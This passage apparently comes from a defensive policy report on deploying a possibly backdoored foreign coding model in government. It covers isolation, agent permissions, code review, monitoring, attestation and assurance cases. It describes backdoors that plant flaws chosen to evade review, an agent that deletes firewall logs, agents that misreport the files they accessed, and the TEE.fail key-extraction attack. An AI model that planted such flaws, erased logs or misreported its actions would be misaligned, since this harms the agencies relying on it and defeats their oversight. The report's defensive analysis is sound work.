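The block has to include DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. A program can put stolen text into the name it looks up, and the request travels to a server the attacker controls. If the list of permitted destinations includes a public code-hosting site, an attacker can also open an account there and use it to collect stolen files. A ministry could avoid this by keeping an internal copy of the software packages its developers need.

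Network isolation doesn't prevent harm from vulnerable code that the assistant writes and somebody later deploys. Suppose the assistant adds a function that sends "error reports" to an outside address. The finished application makes that connection months later from a different machine, so isolating the assistant's server doesn't block it. An allow list for the application's outgoing connections would block these reports, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from exploiting a weak password check from outside.

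### Giving the model few permissions

A model that only returns text does no harm until somebody uses the text, but an agent can act directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. If it could write only to the folders that hold the software, an attempt to delete the logs would fail, whether it came from an insider's request or a backdoor.

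ANSSI advises against letting an AI system carry out critical actions automatically, such as bank transfers or the creation of privileged accounts. The Australian guidance says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Its examples include outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records.

A coding assistant could be limited to a separate copy of the code, given no passwords for live systems and prevented from approving its own changes. These limits prevent direct sabotage, but the model can still do harm within its permissions, which have to include proposing code. Human approval also becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Someone who has to approve 300 requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to reserve approval for a few serious actions.

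### Checking the code with independent tools

People and programs can check the code a model writes, even though nobody can read its weights to find out what it will do. ANSSI asks for human checks, regular automatic analysis of the source code and particular care with sensitive modules. The analysis tools should be independent of the model. If a second AI model reviews the code, it should not share an ancestor with the first, because both could have inherited the same backdoor.

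A static analyser searches code for known mistakes, such as a password stored in plain text. A dependency checker checks that a program's packages exist and have no known flaws. Tests run the program and try things that should fail, such as logging in with an expired account. These tools catch many ordinary flaws, whether the cause is a backdoor or careless training data.

Analysers are much worse at finding mistakes that depend on what the program is for. If a grants system should let officials see only their own region's files, and the code makes an exception for one job title, an analyser has no way to detect that the exception is wrong, but a reviewer who knows the rules might notice.

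Suppose a year of the assistant's code contains 40 vulnerabilities, the tools find 60 percent of them, and human reviewers find half of the remaining 16. Eight would be left. This is optimistic even for accidental flaws, because those that tools miss are often hard for people to find too. An attacker who planted a backdoor could choose flaws that get past common tools, and might get all of them through.

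Review also requires staff, and ANSSI and BSI's *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) recommends enlarging quality-assurance teams to match the extra code that developers produce. It also says developers should generally check and reproduce generated code themselves. Other kinds of output are harder to check than code. For example, no standard tool can detect a slight bias towards one side in a summary of a trade dispute.

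### Logging and continuous monitoring

The NSA recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. For an agent, the buyer would also record every file it opened, every command it ran and every connection it attempted. The Australian guidance advises running agents where they can't write to the logs, so that neither a backdoor nor an attacker's prompt can make them erase the evidence.

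Logs prevent very little by themselves, but they can limit how long harm continues. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that a certain phrase makes the model write insecure login code. A ministry with complete logs can search for the phrase and find which applications contain the resulting code. Without logs, it would have to review everything the model ever wrote. Logs can't undo the leak of a file. They also contain sensitive prompts, so they need protection too.

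Storage is rarely the obstacle to keeping logs for a simple assistant. If 200 developers each make 50 requests a day, and each request and its answer take up 10 kilobytes, the logs for a year of 250 working days take up about 25 gigabytes. Agents produce far more, and the Australian guidance warns that their logs can be repetitive and poorly structured, which makes useful information hard to find.

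Continuous monitoring means examining these records while the model is in use. Its great advantage over a one-time evaluation is that nobody has to guess the trigger in advance, because monitoring is already running when the real one occurs. But the harm may already be under way by then, and somebody still has to recognise it.

A coding model on an isolated server has no reason to contact the internet, so a single blocked attempt justifies an investigation. Other signals are statistical. Suppose an analyser normally flags 10 percent of the model's changes, but in one project it flags 40 out of 200. The expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of about four, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The project may simply involve older code, so an investigator should check that first. If a backdoor added only one flaw to the project, this method would almost certainly miss it.

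The Australian guidance also recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's own reports with the system's logs. If the agent reports reading two files but the operating system recorded 50, the discrepancy is a warning sign even if nobody knows what triggered the behaviour.

NIST presents its proof about guardrails as support for security based on continuous monitoring and updates. Monitoring suits a buyer who keeps the certified weights, but updating the weights would mean leaving the certified version. The buyer can still update the filters, analysers and backdoor scanners around the model, and run each new scanner on the stored model file. If the buyer installs new weights, the NSA advises a full evaluation first and a way to return quickly to the last good version, though returning doesn't repair code that the new model has already written.

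### What hardware attestation proves

A buyer with its own server can check the files on it directly. When somebody else runs the server, hardware attestation can provide evidence of what it has loaded. The Australian guidance asks for agents to prove in this way that they run expected and unmodified code, but doesn't explain how. A typical procedure works like this:

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a hash of the next piece before running it. A protected part of the hardware keeps the result in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite.
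2. The inference software hashes the weights, tokenizer, chat template and system prompt, and adds those hashes too. If it skips this step, the result covers the software but not the model.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, which stops the provider from replaying an old report.
4. The hardware signs the register's value and the random number with a secret key. The chip's manufacturer has issued a certificate for that key.
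5. The customer checks the signature and compares the value with the one that a laboratory published for the evaluated configuration.

If R is the register's value, m is a new measurement and H is the hash function, each addition follows the rule

R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ m),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined together. Changing any file, or the order of loading, produces a different final value.

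The signed report has to be tied to the encrypted connection the customer uses. Otherwise the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

A correct report identifies the model but does not show whether it is harmless. If the laboratory missed a backdoor in the weights it evaluated, those weights will still produce the expected value every time.

Attestation also depends on the hardware's key staying secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a hosting provider has.

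### An assurance case for an invented ministry

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence in a written argument that links each security claim to its evidence and lists what remains unproven. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have long used similar documents to argue that their systems are safe.

In this invented example, a ministry with 200 developers wants to use a foreign open-weight model to write internal software, including a leave-booking system and a database of grants. The government of the country where the model was developed can compel the developer to cooperate. The model has an EAL4 certificate covering user login, session separation and logging. The certificate's target of evaluation also includes the weights, which no published certificate appears to include. The ministry would run the model on its own servers, with no internet connection.

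The ministry could claim that no data leaves through the model's server, and support this with firewall rules and attempts to get past them. It could also claim that no generated code reaches a live application without passing the analysers, a human reviewer and the tests, and support this with records showing that nobody bypassed the checks. It shouldn't make the broader claim that the model is free of backdoors, because it couldn't support it.

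| | What the certificate shows | What further evidence is available | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions | Login, session separation and logging met the stated requirements in the evaluated configuration | A penetration test of the ministry's own installation | Flaws discovered since the evaluation, or assumptions that the ministry doesn't fulfil |
| Hidden behaviour | Nothing, unless the security target included a search for backdoors | Backdoor scans with a measured detection rate, tests on the ministry's own requests, and results from code review | A rare trigger that produces a flaw the reviewers miss |
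| Data origin | At most, who could change the data that the developer listed | The public summary, a bill of materials and lineage tests | Poisoned documents that nobody has discovered |
| Later changes | Nothing about later versions | Hash checks whenever the model starts, and a record of every configuration change | Known flaws in an old version, or an update that nobody has evaluated |
| Supplier | Possibly, how the developer controlled access at its sites | The developer's ownership, the laws it is subject to and official risk assessments | Support may end, or a foreign government may learn of a flaw first |

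The ministry can use rough numbers to see which controls matter most. Suppose its security staff estimate a 5 percent chance that the model has a backdoor, a 30 percent chance that a backdoor would produce a serious flaw in the ministry's software, and a 20 percent chance that such a flaw would get past review. Multiplying these gives a 0.3 percent chance that a backdoor leads to a serious flaw that review misses. But an attacker who could hide a backdoor from scanners would probably also choose flaws that are hard to spot. If 80 percent of those got past review, the result would be 1.2 percent. These numbers are guesses, so the ministry shouldn't present either result as a measured risk.

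They still help with the decision. The ministry can do little about the first two numbers, but it can avoid relying on the third for its most sensitive code. It might let the model write the leave-booking system, where a leak of holiday dates would be embarrassing but bearable, and have people write the login functions and anything that pays out grants. It would also keep the two systems apart so that a flaw in one didn't expose the other.

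This would fit the Australian guidance to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and ANSSI's advice to have a way of working without AI if the system fails.

Someone who didn't write the case should try to refute it. They might find that developers can copy generated code into a live system during an emergency, which would contradict the second claim. The case should also list the events that would reopen it, such as new weights, a new tool connection or the discovery of a backdoor in a related model.

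### The same model on the provider's servers

Now suppose that the provider hosts the model and everything else stays the same. Four of the five rows change.

| | Does the row change? | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Security functions | Yes | The assumption that administrators are trustworthy now concerns the provider's staff |
| Hidden behaviour | Yes | The ministry can't scan the weights or block the server's connections |
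| Data origin | No | The weights learned from the same data, provided that the server really runs them |
| Later changes | Yes | The provider can alter the weights, software or system prompt without telling the ministry |
| Supplier | Yes | A foreign government could demand stored prompts or have the service cut off |

Every prompt leaves the ministry's network, so its first claim is no longer true. An attacker wouldn't need a backdoor to upload internal code, since the developers would send it to the provider themselves. The ministry would have to decide which code it was willing to disclose to the provider and possibly to the provider's government.

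Attestation could restore some of the evidence about later changes. It could also support a promise that administrators can't read the prompts, if the hardware encrypts its memory and the attested software doesn't pass them on. But the provider would still have the machines in its building and could switch them off.

Code review, limited permissions and the ministry's log of its own requests would work much as before. The NSA's guidance excludes organisations using AI systems deployed by others, so the ministry would have to get much of its official advice from other sources.

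### Cost, small buyers and shared evaluation

A small buyer may not be able to do all this. Sai Molige of the security company Forescout says in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* that Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90 percent less to run. But running the model is only part of the cost. Another expert in the article says organisations that host a model themselves need extra technical skill and have to secure and maintain it.

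If a town's five developers together save 15 hours a week by using a model and spend six of them on extra review, the town still gains nine hours, but only if somebody there is qualified to do the reviewing. Some other measures are cheap or free, such as adding a firewall rule, using one of the good free analysers, and refusing to give an agent the password to the payroll system.

The town could also pay a domestic company to host the open weights, so that the model's developer has no access to the prompts. The town would have to trust the hosting company, but that company would be subject to the laws of the town's own country. For sensitive data in a public cloud, ANSSI recommends hosting companies with the French SecNumCloud qualification.

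Evaluating the weights is the easiest part to share, because everyone who downloads a release gets the same file. One laboratory can search it for backdoors and publish the file's hash, the methods used and their detection rates. If this cost €2 million and 400 towns split the bill equally, each would pay €5,000. National agencies could also provide a ready-made installation with strict firewall rules. Each town would still have to test its own system prompt and tools.

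The EU is building public evaluation capacity, although for a somewhat different purpose. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU. ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, gives the UK's AI Security Institute as the main example, because it tested Anthropic's Mythos when most European bodies had no access. The Commission plans to invite bids for an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity and is due to start work in 2027.

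This body will assess systemic risks, such as a model helping criminals attack power grids, and check whether the developer's safeguards work. It won't be a conformity assessment body, so a town shouldn't expect it to certify a coding assistant. The action plan doesn't mention a search for backdoors. The Commission could add one for widely used open-weight models, since the evaluators will need similar skills and equipment for their other work.

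The Commission's AI Office has set up a consortium of Capgemini, Wavestone and the French testing laboratory LNE to develop evaluations of cyber risks and carry out assessments on request, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports. The article doesn't say whether the consortium will run the capacity planned for 2027. Its work concerns what attackers could do with advanced models rather than what a model might do to its user.

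The testing platform that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building comes closer to meeting a buyer's needs, because participants can try out AI for cybersecurity work in a controlled environment. But they must pay their own costs, bring their own tools and take responsibility for their methods. That suits a power company better than a small town, which would benefit more from published results.

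If 400 towns share one laboratory's evaluation and the laboratory misses a backdoor, all 400 are exposed. Using two laboratories with different methods would reduce this risk but cost more.

Until such a service exists, a town with no one to review code can still limit what it uses the model for. It could let the model draft documentation or write small programs that never handle personal data, and buy its payroll software from a supplier that reviews its own code.
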